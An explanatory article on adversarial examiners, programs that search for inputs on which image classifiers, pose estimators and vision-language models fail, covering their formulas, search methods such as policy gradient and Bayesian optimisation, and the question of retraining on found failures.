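# Adversarial examiners of trained models, and whether to retrain a model on the failures they find

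## What is an adversarial examiner?

An adversarial examiner is a program, often itself a machine-learning model, that searches for inputs on which a trained model gives wrong answers. It chooses each new input based on the model's results on earlier ones. Four computer-vision researchers at Johns Hopkins University introduced the term in *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), first posted in November 2019. They examined programs that recognise objects in pictures. One of the four, Alan Yuille, later helped to build an examiner for software that estimates human body poses. Other groups have built examiners for vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

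The examined model is the model under test. It usually stays frozen during the examination, meaning its weights (the internal numbers set during training) do not change. A query is one test input given to the model, together with the result. The failure set is all the inputs the model gets wrong, and a failure mode is a group of failures with something in common, such as errors on objects seen from below.

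### The ordinary test and what it misses

The simplest examined model is an image classifier, which takes in an image and returns a score for each label in a fixed list ("lamp", "piano", "cap"). The scores are usually probabilities that add up to one. A loss function compares the model's output with the correct label and returns a number that is higher for worse answers. The crudest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Shu and colleagues used minus the probability that the model puts on the correct label, so the loss ranges from −1, when the model is certain of the correct label, to 0, when it gives that label no probability.

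To find out how good a classifier is, testers hold some labelled images out of its training, run the model on them and average the loss. This is the holdout method. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) distinguishes two quantities that people often confuse. The empirical error is the average loss on the test images. The expected error is the average loss over an unlimited supply of new images from the same source, which is what testers want to know. The empirical error is a good estimate of the expected error if the test images are independent of the model, they are drawn independently from one unchanging source, and there are enough of them. Under these conditions, the test is a sound measure of average-case performance, meaning how well the model does on typical inputs.

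Shu and colleagues use a driving model to show the problem with averages. In their example, the test set contains a million images of ordinary road, where the car should keep driving, and one image with a baby in front of the car, where it should stop. A model that always keeps driving gets 1,000,000 of the 1,000,001 images right, or 99.9999%. It would score higher than a model that stops for the baby but brakes needlessly on two of the ordinary images.

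That figure is correct as an average, but it counts every mistake equally, so it is a poor measure of worst-case performance, which is how the model does on the hardest inputs it could legitimately face. Giving the baby image a much larger loss would fix the example, but only because somebody already thought of the baby and put it in the test set. In practice, the test set may not include such an image. Yuille and Liu (2018), two of the researchers who later proposed the examiner, point out in their opinion paper *Deep Nets* that datasets for training autonomous vehicles almost never contain babies sitting in the road.

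Collecting more images doesn't help much either. Yuille and Liu consider a graphics program that draws a single object using 13 settings, such as camera position, lighting and texture. With 1,000 possible values for each setting, the program can produce 10<sup>39</sup> different images, whereas a person sees roughly 10<sup>9</sup> in a year. No test set will cover that many images, so a tester who wants to find the model's failures has to search for them.

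### The two formulas

Ordinary evaluation, in the notation of Shu and colleagues, is

$$E = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[L(f(x), y(x))\big] \approx \frac{L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_N}{N}$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as an image, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the distribution of inputs, which determines how often each kind of image appears. The model's output is $f(x)$, the correct label is $y(x)$, and $L$ is the loss. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all inputs that $\mathcal{P}$ could produce. Nobody can run the model on all of them, so testers draw $N$ inputs, $x_1$ to $x_N$, and average the model's losses on them, $L_1$ to $L_N$, which gives the right-hand side.

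The examiner's formula starts one step further back, with the thing in the picture:

$$E_{\text{examiner}} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{Q}}\Big[\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} L\big(f(g(z, s)), y(z)\big)\Big] \approx \frac{M_1 + M_2 + \dots + M_N}{N}$$

Now $z$ is an object, such as a three-dimensional computer model of a lamp, and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the distribution that objects come from. The variable $s$ describes the viewing conditions, which are everything else that affects the picture, such as the camera's position and the brightness of the light. The rendering program $g$ takes the object and the viewing conditions and produces an image, so $g(z,s)$ replaces the earlier $x$. The search space $\mathcal{S}$ contains all the viewing conditions the examiner may choose from. The "max" means that each object contributes its largest loss over all these conditions, whereas the ordinary formula uses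 whatever condition the sample happened to include. On the right-hand side, $M_1$ to $M_N$ are these largest losses for a sample of $N$ objects.

The correct label $y(z)$ depends only on the object. The researchers therefore have to choose $\mathcal{S}$ so that a human would still give the picture the same label under every permitted condition. For example, $\mathcal{S}$ can include glaring light if a lamp is still recognizable in it, but not total darkness, because the picture would be entirely black and a wrong label would not show a flaw in the model.

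The objects in the experiments came from ShapeNet, a library of about 51,000 three-dimensional models in 55 classes. Twelve numbers defined each scene. Three set the direction of the sun, which the researchers picked at random and then held constant. The examiner controlled the other nine, each within set bounds: the strength of the sun, the strength, distance and position of a second light, and the distance, position and tilt of the camera.

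A made-up example with two objects and three viewing conditions shows how the formulas can give different results. Each entry is the probability a classifier assigns to the correct label.

| Object | From the front | From the side | From below | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Aeroplane | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

If all three views are equally common, ordinary evaluation gives the average of 0.60 and 0.87, about 0.73. Examination gives the average of 0.10 and 0.80, which is 0.45, higher than the worst case in the table, 0.10. The examiner's score therefore takes the worst case over viewing conditions for each object, then averages over objects.

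The baby in the road changes the right action from driving to stopping, so it cannot be one of the viewing conditions in $\mathcal{S}$, which must leave the correct answer unchanged. The baby scene has to be its own $z$, and the average over $z$ still gives it a weight of one in a million. The inner maximum finds the light and camera angle at which a model fails to see the baby, but it does not increase that weight. Shu and colleagues describe a special case in which their score equals the absolute worst case, where $\mathcal{S}$ is so rich that any two objects can yield the same picture. But if every picture keeps the label of its object, two objects that yield the same picture must have the same label, so this can only happen within a single class.

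The experiments partly avoided the problem by departing from the formula. Instead of sampling objects from $\mathcal{Q}$, the researchers took one object from each class, which gave rare classes as much weight as common ones. They chose the object that the model recognised most confidently. Even so, ResNet34, a standard classifier, assigned the correct label an average probability of only 69% before the search began. After 500 queries per object, the more effective of the two examiners they tried had reduced this to 13%.

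Nobody can calculate the maximum in the second formula exactly, because a renderer followed by a neural network gives no equation to solve. The examiner approximates it with a limited number of queries, using a search method such as reinforcement learning or Bayesian optimisation. The largest loss it finds is therefore at most the true maximum. Any failure it finds is real, assuming the label is right, but if it finds none, the search may have missed some.

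### Tests, interviews and attacks

Shu and colleagues compare a fixed test set to a standardised test and an examiner to an interview. Everyone answers the same questions on a standardised test, so the questions have to cover the subject in general. An interviewer can start with general topics and then keep asking about the one where the candidate seems weak. Similarly, two models tested by the same examiner will usually see different images. For one lamp in the experiments, the classifier averaged around 80% on the correct label under randomly chosen conditions, but the examiner's queries moved towards strong lighting, where the classifier did badly.

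Models are harder to compare under an adversarial examiner than on a fixed test set, where they all answer the same questions. A higher score under an examiner may mean that the model is better or that the search for failures went less well. The examiner also breaks the first of the conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka list, because it chooses inputs based on how the model responded to earlier ones. The share of its queries that end in failure is therefore not an estimate of how often the model will fail in use. Safety engineers also make this distinction. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) use the word "falsification" for finding disturbances that make a system fail, and treat estimating the probability of failure as a separate task.

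The other close relative is the adversarial attack, which gave the examiner its adjective. An attack starts from one given image and changes it very slightly, so that the model's answer changes while a human sees no difference. Yuille and Liu show a photograph of a king penguin that a network classifies correctly, and a version with faint added noise that the same network labels a chihuahua. If a tester attacks every image before averaging, the score is

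$$E_{\text{attack}} \approx \frac{A_1 + A_2 + \dots + A_N}{N}, \qquad A_i = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f(x_i + \delta), y(x_i)\big)$$

where $A_i$ is the largest loss that an attack on image $x_i$ can bring about, $\delta$ is the change to the pixels of that image, and $\Delta$ is the set of permitted, very small changes. This has the same shape as the examiner's formula, a maximum inside an average. The difference is in what the maximum ranges over. An attack begins at a natural starting point, the unchanged image with $\delta = 0$, and stays close to it. A lamp has no natural viewpoint or lighting, so the examiner has to begin with the whole of $\mathcal{S}$, and two neighbouring queries may look nothing alike. Shu and colleagues argue that this gives a more global picture of where a model is weak, and one that is easier to act on. "Fails when seen from below" does seem more useful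 to an engineer than a pattern of noise, at least if the failures really cluster that way.

Attacks and examiners also differ in why the correct answer should stay the same. In an attack, the change is too small to alter it. With a renderer, the answer is still "lamp" because the program put a lamp in the scene. Methods without a renderer need another guarantee. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) aim for changes larger than an attack makes but smaller than a move to a new kind of data, such as from photographs to sketches. A language model adds details to a caption, an image generator draws the result, and a separate object detector discards any picture in which it cannot find the labelled object. A stand-in classifier then processes the remaining pictures, and the next round of edits starts from the caption that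 gave the highest loss. Image classifiers lost about 45% of their accuracy on the resulting pictures.

That method also has features of both an interview and a standardised test. Its search adapts only to the stand-in classifier, and all the other models then get the same finished test.

### What people do with the failures

In its most limited use, an examiner tests a frozen model and reports the failures it finds. Sorokin and Friedl (2026) did this in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, with models that describe the inside of a car from a camera image, including two BMW prototypes. The examiner varied scene features such as the driver's build, the seat belt, the luggage and the lighting. A model failed a test if it got at least one of the features in question wrong. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 60% of the examiner's scenes caused failures, compared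 with 38% of randomly chosen scenes. When only more serious errors counted, the figures were 15.2% and 1.5%, the tenfold difference they report as their best result.

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, also kept the examined model fixed. They trained only a questioner, to ask questions about photographs that the examined model would get wrong. A third model checked that each question was fair and marked the answer. In one pairing, the examined model failed 32% of the valid questions from an untrained questioner and 48% of those from a trained one. In their introduction, they also ask how such failures could help to improve the models.

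One way is to examine the model once, then train it further on the failures, labelled with the correct answers. In *PoseExaminer*, Liu, Kortylewski and Yuille (2023) did this with programs that estimate the pose and shape of a human body from a photograph. They searched for poses that the programs got wrong, fine-tuned the programs on them, and reported gains on both synthetic images and standard benchmarks of real images.

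Searching for failures and training can also alternate, with a new search after each round of training. The best-known version is adversarial training, which searches for new failures in the current model throughout training. Yuille and Liu describe it as treating attack images as extra training data, and Sivakumar and colleagues still call it the primary defense against attacks.

Shu and colleagues did not retrain a model on their examiner's findings; they only tested and reported. They write in their abstract that the sequence of test data is meant to serve as "constructive feedback" for improving the model, but in their conclusion they leave training on the examples to future work. They also distinguish their work from earlier projects that used synthetic data to improve a model step by step.

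Retraining a model on the failures an examiner finds may not be enough to fix them. A road safety case gives reason for caution, though it involved a software update and is not known to have involved retraining on an examiner's findings. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) concerns driverless cars that passed school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms. Waymo said it had finished updating all affected vehicles in November 2025. According to the US safety regulator, most of the incidents happened after that, and it is now reviewing whether the remedy was adequate.

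Training a model on the failures an examiner finds may repair the weakness behind them or only teach the model those particular cases. Once the findings become training data, they are also no longer independent of the model, so it is unclear whether the same examiner can still judge the result.

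## How does an examiner search for failures?

Shu and colleagues let their examiner control nine numbers that determine a picture. With 100 possible values for each number, there are 100<sup>9</sup>, or 10<sup>18</sup>, possible pictures of a single lamp. Rendering and classifying them all at 10,000 pictures a second would take about three million years, and the examiner had only 500 steps for its search.

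Random guessing works well enough when failures are common. If a model fails under one viewing condition in ten, ten random queries will probably find a failure. If it fails under one in a million, 500 random queries have about a 0.05% chance of finding one. To do better, an examiner has to learn from the queries on which the model did not fail. Suppose the model still answers correctly as the light gets stronger, but its confidence in the correct label drops from 90% to 60%. That drop is a reason to try an even stronger light. This kind of adaptive search depends on such hints, so it has little advantage over random guessing when a failure is surrounded by inputs that the model handles well.

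### The procedure

The procedure needs the frozen model, the rendering program, the loss function, the search space and a number of steps, T. For each object it runs like this:

1. Start a new examiner, with no information except the limits of the search space.
2. The examiner proposes a set of viewing conditions.
3. The renderer draws the object under those conditions, and the model classifies the picture.
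4. The loss function scores the output.
5. The examiner updates itself using the conditions and the loss, then goes back to step 2.
6. After T steps, the procedure records the last loss.

The final score is the average of the recorded losses over all the objects.

The examiner has no access to the model's weights and gets back only a number. It also doesn't need to know in advance how a slightly brighter light would change the loss, information an ordinary renderer cannot provide. The same loop therefore works for any model, as long as there is some way to make inputs and score outputs.

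Step 1 is wasteful because an examiner that has learned that glaring light hides lamps has to start from scratch on the next object. Step 6 is odder because it records the last loss, while the examiner's formula uses the largest. If query 300 produced a loss of −0.05 and query 500 produced −0.40, the score uses −0.40, although −0.05 is the larger loss. This can make a search that keeps trying new places to the end look weaker than it was, but it has little effect on a search that settles on the worst place it has found.

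### Policy gradient: storing probabilities

Shu and colleagues built two examiners for this loop. One divides each of the nine ranges into 100 evenly spaced values and learns a probability for trying each value. A table with a probability for every combination would need 10<sup>18</sup> entries, so a small recurrent network (one that works through a sequence item by item and keeps a memory of earlier items) picks the nine values in turn. It outputs 100 probabilities for the strength of the second light, draws a value at random according to them, takes that value as input, and outputs 100 probabilities for the strength of the sun. It continues until it has set the tilt of the camera. Since each choice depends on the earlier ones, the network can learn combinations, such as a strong light with a low camera. The order of the factors made little difference: a version that set the camera first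 found the same weaknesses for a lamp.

The network learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries things and makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The reward $R$ is the examined model's loss. The update rule, called policy gradient, is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] \approx \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} R_b\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(s_b)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $s_b$ is one of a batch of $B$ sampled scenes (32 in the experiments), and $P_\theta(s_b)$ is the probability the network gave that scene. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(s_b)$ is the direction in which to change the weights to make scene $s_b$ more likely. The rule multiplies each scene's gradient by its reward, adds up the results, and moves the weights a small step in the direction of the sum.

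A made-up case with a single factor shows what one update does. There are three light settings, dim, normal and glaring, and they start equally likely. The classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 in dim light, 0.6 in normal light and 0.1 in glaring light. The loss is minus that probability, so the rewards are −0.9, −0.6 and −0.1. Each setting $a$ has a score $\theta(a)$, starting at zero, and its probability is

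$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta(a')}}$$

For this simple case, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact update that the random samples approximate:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}(a) = \theta(a) + \eta\,\pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big)$$

The step size is $\eta$, the reward for setting $a$ is $r(a)$, and $\bar r$ is the average reward under the current probabilities, here −0.533. A step size of 5, which is very large but makes the effect easy to see, gives the following numbers.

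| Light | Probability before | Reward | Reward minus average | New score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | 33% | −0.9 | −0.367 | −0.611 | 16% |
| Normal | 33% | −0.6 | −0.067 | −0.111 | 26% |
| Glaring | 33% | −0.1 | +0.433 | +0.722 | 59% |

The classifier's average probability on the correct label, over the pictures the examiner would now draw, falls from 53% to 35%. A second step of the same size moves the probabilities of the three light settings to about 7%, 12% and 81%, and the average falls to 21%.

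Because of the factor $\pi(a)$ in the update, the score of a setting that the examiner rarely tries hardly changes, however badly the model does on it. Suppose that the three settings start at 49.5%, 49.5% and 1% instead, with glaring light, where the model does worst, at 1%. After one step, normal light has jumped to 67% and glaring light has slipped to 0.98%. The examiner has moved towards a lesser failure because it was already trying that setting often. Random sampling makes this worse, since only about one in four batches of 32 would include a setting with a probability of 1%.

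Mei and colleagues prove that, with exact updates and a small enough step, the best option's probability still approaches 1. Their proof assumes a table with a separate score for every option, and the speed it guarantees depends on how small the best option's probability gets during training. The guarantee does not extend to a recurrent network trained on sampled batches.

### Bayesian optimisation: storing losses

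The other examiner records the loss under each viewing condition it tests. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses this record to predict the loss under untested conditions and to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. It assumes that similar conditions give similar losses. If the examined model did badly with the camera 60 degrees below the object, the Gaussian process will predict a high loss at 55 degrees, with little uncertainty. For a camera overhead, it will predict a loss near the average, with high uncertainty.

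In the notation of Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, slightly adapted, the prediction $\mu$ and the uncertainty $\sigma$ for an untested condition $s$ are

$$\mu(s) = k(s)^{\top}(K + \lambda I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(s) = k(s,s) - k(s)^{\top}(K + \lambda I)^{-1} k(s)$$

The list $y$ contains the losses observed so far. The table $K$ holds the similarity between every pair of tested conditions, and $k(s)$ lists the similarity between $s$ and each tested condition. The similarity of $s$ to itself, $k(s,s)$, sets the uncertainty before any tests. The constant $\lambda$ allows for noise, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of the observed losses. The uncertainty depends only on which conditions the examiner has tested, not on the losses it observed.

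The examiner then has to pick its next query. Srinivas and colleagues explain why two obvious rules fail. Always testing where the predicted loss is highest is too greedy and tends to get stuck near the first decent failure. Always testing where the uncertainty is highest spends queries all over the search space, including places where the model is clearly fine. Their rule, which Shu and colleagues adopted, adds the two quantities:

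$$s_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}}\big[\mu(s) + w\,\sigma(s)\big]$$

The sum is called an upper confidence bound because it is roughly the highest loss still plausible at $s$. The weight $w$ sets how much uncertainty counts. For example, a condition near a known failure might have a predicted loss of −0.30 and an uncertainty of 0.05, while one far from any tested so far has a predicted loss of −0.50 and an uncertainty of 0.20. With a weight of 1, the bounds are −0.25 and −0.30, so the examiner tests the condition near the known failure. With a weight of 2, they are −0.20 and −0.10, so it tests the distant one.

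This remedies the 1% problem above, because a region that the examiner has neglected keeps its high uncertainty, so the examiner eventually queries it. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the true maximum shrinks towards zero as queries accumulate, provided the losses are as smooth as the Gaussian process assumes. However, their bound weakens quickly as the number of factors grows, and it is too loose to be useful with nine factors and 500 queries.

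Both formulas contain the inverse of a table with one row and one column for every query so far. The computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of queries. With twenty times as many queries, one exact update takes about 8,000 times as much work.

| | Recurrent network with policy gradient | Gaussian process with upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores | How often to try each setting | Every tested setting and its loss |
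| Values it can choose | 100 fixed values per factor | Any value in the range |
| What it costs | Many queries, but no update costs more than the last | Few queries, but each update costs more than the last |
| What it suits | Long searches with cheap queries | Short searches with expensive queries |

The results fit the table. On ResNet34, the Gaussian process had lowered the average probability on the correct label to 55% after 100 steps, while the recurrent network had barely lowered it from 69%. After 500 steps, the average was 46% with the Gaussian process and 13% with the recurrent network. Shu and colleagues conclude that the recurrent network sticks more closely to the weaknesses it finds. That seems right, but the comparison probably favors the recurrent network, because the score uses the last query, which for a Gaussian process may well be exploratory. Shu and colleagues also do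 not say whether one step of the recurrent network means one picture or a batch of 32. If it means a batch, the recurrent network used 16,000 pictures per object.

### Newer Bayesian examiners

Examiners still use the upper confidence bound, with changes to reduce computation. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) allows 10,000 queries for each starting photograph. That is far too many for an ordinary Gaussian process, so it uses one that summarises the queries with between 64 and 256 reference points. It also shrinks the search space by finding the parts of the photograph that most influence the model's answer and laying a coarse grid over them. Finding those parts requires access to the inside of the model. For ImageNet photographs, the grid has 16 cells, compared with 50,176 pixels in the full image.

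Duan and colleagues' method alters a given photograph, so it is closer to an attack than Shu and colleagues' examiner is, but it still aims to find many kinds of failure. It pushes the model towards one wrong label for a fixed number of queries, then starts again from the original photograph with another wrong label. On two ImageNet classifiers, it changed the answer for all 100 starting photographs. One of the older methods in the comparison did too, but Duan and colleagues' method found more failures with the same number of queries, spread over more wrong labels. They count any changed answer as a failure, without checking whether the new answer is wrong for the altered picture.

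In *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025), a language model proposes tests, describing each one with keywords chosen from lists, such as "sunset", "overcast" and "tall mountains". A set of Gaussian processes tracks which descriptions have led to failures, and on a fixed share of the steps it selects the test instead of the language model. This worked better than letting the language model decide when to look up the Gaussian processes' uncertainty, partly because the language model sometimes repeated tests.

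In an experiment with coloured digits, Martin and colleagues showed how much a search depends on hints from earlier failures. They trained classifiers on ten digits in ten colours, each time leaving out every 7, everything in cyan, or ten digit-colour pairs picked at random. The examiner did much better with the missing digit and the missing colour than with the ten unrelated pairs. After a few failures on cyan digits, it can try more cyan digits, but a failure on a green 4 gives it no reason to try a pink 9. They also warn that a search which concentrates on exploiting known patterns can miss failures unrelated to them. A tester could try all 100 combinations, so the experiment demonstrates the principle more than it tests its practical value. Their other experiment, on software that spots approaching aircraft, had 1,440 combinations.

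### PoseExaminer: from single failures to regions

A human pose has many more adjustable numbers than the nine in a lamp picture. *PoseExaminer*, by Liu and colleagues, describes a pose by the rotation of 21 joints about three axes each, or 63 angles. Most random combinations of these angles are physically impossible, so the search starts in a simplified space. The examiner chooses 32 numbers, and a neural network trained on recorded human movement turns them into a plausible set of joint angles.

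The examined program predicts joint positions rather than a label, so its error is the average distance, in millimetres, between each joint's predicted and true positions. Liu and colleagues count an average error above 90 millimetres as a failure.

Instead of one examiner they run 320 at once, which they call agents. Each agent is a cloud of probability around a point in the 32-dimensional space. It draws 50 poses from the cloud, has the simulator render them, gets back the errors, and moves the centre of the cloud by policy gradient. Its objective has two parts:

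$$\text{objective} = \text{average error of the examined program} + 0.2 \times \text{distance from the other agents}$$

The error term pulls an agent towards poses that the program gets wrong, while the distance term pushes it away from the other agents so that they don't all converge on the same failure. (The paper prints the reward as a constant minus the error, which would send the agents towards easy poses. The text and the stopping rule both require high error, so the sign looks like a mistake.) The error term uses distances in the flat picture and ignores depth, because depth is often ambiguous in a single picture and the agents would otherwise exploit that. An agent stops when its error in three dimensions, averaged over ten rounds, passes 90 millimetres, or after 300 rounds. If all 320 agents ran for 300 rounds, at 50 pictures per agent per round, they would use 4.8 million pictures.

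At this stage each successful agent has a single bad pose. The next phase finds out how far the failure extends, and it works directly with the 63 angles. It surrounds the bad pose with a box, which starts with no width at all, and widens it one joint at a time, from the trunk outwards to the limbs:

1. Pick a joint and sample poses just beyond the current edge of the box for that joint.
2. Render them and run the examined program.
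3. If even the smallest error among them is above 90 millimetres, and the poses are physically possible, move the edge outwards. Otherwise leave it.

The size of each step depends on how far the smallest error is above the threshold. When it is 45 millimetres or more above, the edge moves by 0.05 radians, about three degrees. Close to the threshold, the edge moves by a tenth of that.

Liu and colleagues examined four pose estimators, published between 2018 and 2021.

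| Examined program | Agents that found a failure | Average region size (radians) | Sampled poses in the regions that were not failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMR | 97.5% | 8.5 | 0.4% |
| SPIN | 95.0% | 5.4 | 0.9% |
| HMR-EFT | 84.1% | 4.7 | 1.2% |
| PARE | 75.3% | 3.9 | 1.3% |

The region size combines the widths of the box in all 63 directions. If the widths were all equal, a size of 3.9 would mean about 28 degrees for each angle, and 8.5 about 62 degrees. These are large regions, and the last column is good evidence that nearly all the poses inside them are failures. The second phase tests only one joint at a time, so it could easily have produced a box with failures along its edges but not at its corners. When Liu and colleagues drew 200 poses from each box, only about 1% had errors below the threshold. They repeated the check for PARE with 5,000 poses per box, and the share hardly changed.

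The first column shows the share of searches that succeeded, not the failure rate on ordinary poses. The regions are larger when the examiner may try more unusual poses. When Liu and colleagues limited the joints to ranges that cover 20% of a large collection of recorded poses, PARE's average region shrank from 3.9 to 1.7 radians.

The 241 agents that succeeded against PARE may have found fewer than 241 different weaknesses. The distance term works in the 32-dimensional space, and Liu and colleagues point out that distances there do not match distances between poses, so two agents can be far apart in that space and still have found much the same pose. They also don't measure how many of the boxes overlap. When they let the agents vary body shape instead of pose, every agent ended up at either a very thin body or a very heavy one.

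Something similar happened when the search covered several factors together. Turning the whole body to an extreme angle causes errors so easily that the agents chose extreme angles before they had learned anything about poses. Liu and colleagues avoided this by tightly limiting the rotation.

### A trained questioner

In more recent work, the examiner is often itself a large model, like the questioner that Jain and colleagues trained against a frozen vision-language model. Its search space is every question that anyone could ask about a photograph, rather than nine adjustable settings or 63 angles. A single questioner learns from all 1,000 photographs in the experiment, whereas the examiners of Shu and colleagues start afresh for each object.

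In the main experiment, the questioner and the examined model both started as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. The questioner writes two questions about each photograph in one go, so the second can take account of the first. The third model, a larger one called the verifier, marks the answers and counts a question as valid only if it is grammatical, stands on its own, requires looking at the photograph and has one clear answer.

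The reward for a question is

$$R = \lambda_1\,(\delta_{\text{meaning}} + \delta_{\text{opening}})\cdot V\cdot(1 - C) \;-\; \lambda_2\,(1 - V)$$

$V$ is 1 if the question is valid and 0 if not, and $C$ is 1 if the examined model answered correctly and 0 if not. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between reward and penalty.

The term for **failure on a valid question, $V(1-C)$,** equals 1 only when the question is valid and the examined model's answer is wrong. Otherwise it is 0, which makes the positive part of the reward 0 too, so the examiner earns nothing for a trick question with no clear answer, even if the examined model fails on it.

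The **penalty**, $\lambda_2(1-V)$, takes points away for an invalid question, so that question scores lower than a valid one that the examined model gets right. When Jain and colleagues removed the penalty, the share of valid questions fell from 83% to 76%.

The **difference in meaning**, $\delta_{\text{meaning}}$, measures how much a new question differs from those that have already caused failures on the same photograph. The program stores those earlier questions and turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the stored question most similar to the new one and subtracts that similarity from 1, so a rephrased old question scores close to 0.

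The **difference in opening**, $\delta_{\text{opening}}$, is $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of times the question's first two words already appear in a memory that covers all the photographs. The first question to begin with "How many" gets 1, and the hundredth gets 0.01.

For example, two valid questions might both cause a wrong answer, with $\lambda_1$ set to 1. One has a similarity of 0.95 to an earlier failure and an opening that has come up 99 times, so it earns 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. The other has a similarity of 0.4 and an opening that has come up once, so it earns 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, about 18 times as much. The memories keep growing during training, so the reward for any one trick keeps falling and the questioner has to find new ones.

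The update derives from the one in the three-lights example. The questioner writes a group of alternative outputs for each photograph. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. It also limits how far the questioner can move from its previous version and from a reference model.

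The questioner can't tell when the examined model came close to failing, because each answer is simply right or wrong. Shu and colleagues, in contrast, could see the classifier's confidence fall from 90% to 60%. If the examined model answered every question in a group correctly and all the questions were valid, every reward would be zero and the questioner would learn nothing from that group. The method therefore needs an examined model that already fails fairly often, and this one failed 32.2% of the untrained questioner's valid questions.

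Training raised the failure rate to 47.6% with almost no change in the share of valid questions. Fine-tuning the questioner on questions from existing collections of known weaknesses before applying reinforcement learning brought the failure rate to 50.7%. A separate model that was not used in training marked these final results, and human checks broadly supported its judgements.

The questions also changed over time. Early ones were short and named the object. Later ones described it by its position or texture, so the examined model had to identify the object before answering. Questions about estimating quantities were common at first and then became rarer, while questions about identity and anomalies appeared late. A reward that shrinks with repetition should produce this kind of change.

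### High failure rates from a narrow search

Jain and colleagues then trained versions of the questioner without some of the terms in the reward.

| Reward | Failures among valid questions | Variety of openings | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained questioner | 32.2% | 0.30 | 109 |
| Failure and penalty only | 66.7% | 0.16 | 108 |
| With difference in meaning | 56.5% | 0.19 | 118 |
| With difference in meaning and opening | 47.6% | 0.53 | 126 |

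The questioner with no diversity terms was by far the most successful at causing failures, which followed two-thirds of its valid questions. It achieved this rate by reusing a few templates, such as questions that begin with "How many". Anyone who ranked examiners by failure rate would pick this version and get a long list of failures, but would learn little about what else the examined model gets wrong.

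This questioner's openings were about half as varied as the untrained questioner's, but its questions tested about the same number of skills. Jain and colleagues estimated that number by having language models label and group the questions. By their measure of variety in meaning, this questioner scored slightly higher than the untrained one (59 against 56), so the repetition was mostly in the type of question. Training with the full reward produced more variety on all three measures, but lowered the failure rate by 19 percentage points.

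The diversity terms work only if they measure the right thing. When $\delta_{\text{opening}}$ measured only the first word of each question instead of the first two, the questioner learned to swap that word and keep the rest of the template. The failure rate went back up to 64%, and the variety of openings fell back to 0.16. The number of questions per photograph involves a similar trade-off. Going from one question to four lowered the failure rate from 49% to 43% but raised the number of skills tested from 78 to 137, presumably because the easy failures in a photograph run out after the first question or two.

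The failure rate also depends on the questioner. Against a newer and larger examined model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the questioner with three billion weights caused failures on 29% of its valid questions, while one with seven billion weights caused failures on 39%.

*FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) sets the range of questions in advance, with 24 abilities, such as counting and reading text, and eight styles of question, such as negation and hypothetical changes to the scene. For a given photograph and ability, a questioner model writes several questions in different styles. A judge scores each question 1 if the examined model gets it wrong, 0 if the model gets it right and −1 if nobody could answer it from the photograph. Training then pairs the best and worst questions in the set and makes the questioner more likely to write the better one relative to the other. Since both questions concern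 the same photograph and ability, the questioner can't raise its score by switching to an ability where failures are easier to find.

Over four rounds, the accuracy of the examined model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, fell from 86.6% to 65.5%. Xu and colleagues also put each round's questions to three other models that had played no part in the training. The failure rate on those models peaked at around the fourth round and then levelled off or fell, while the rate on the examined model kept rising. They interpret this as over-specialisation by the questioner. It suggests that the later gains came more from quirks of the examined model than from questions that are hard in general, which is not necessarily a fault in an examiner meant to find one particular model's weaknesses. They stopped at the fourth round, before the examined model's failure rate had peaked.

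## Are the reported failures real errors of the model?

An examiner reports a failure when the examined model's answer doesn't match the answer on record. The report can be false if the recorded answer is wrong, the picture or question has no clear answer, or another model marked the answer incorrectly. A failure on a simulated picture is also doubtful, because the model may still do well on a photograph of the same thing.

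Checking every reported failure in a large set is impractical, so researchers have asked people to check samples. They have also planted weaknesses in models to see whether an examiner finds them.

### Image classifiers with known gaps in their training

Shu and colleagues ran both their examiners on ResNet34 and on AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier. The table shows the average probability each classifier gave the correct label, over one object from each of the 55 classes.

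| Classifier | Examiner | Before the search | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Recurrent network | 64.0% | 65.9% | 18.9% | 2.3% |
| AlexNet | Gaussian process | 60.1% | 43.6% | 30.0% | 25.4% |
| ResNet34 | Recurrent network | 69.0% | 68.6% | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| ResNet34 | Gaussian process | 64.2% | 54.9% | 48.1% | 45.6% |

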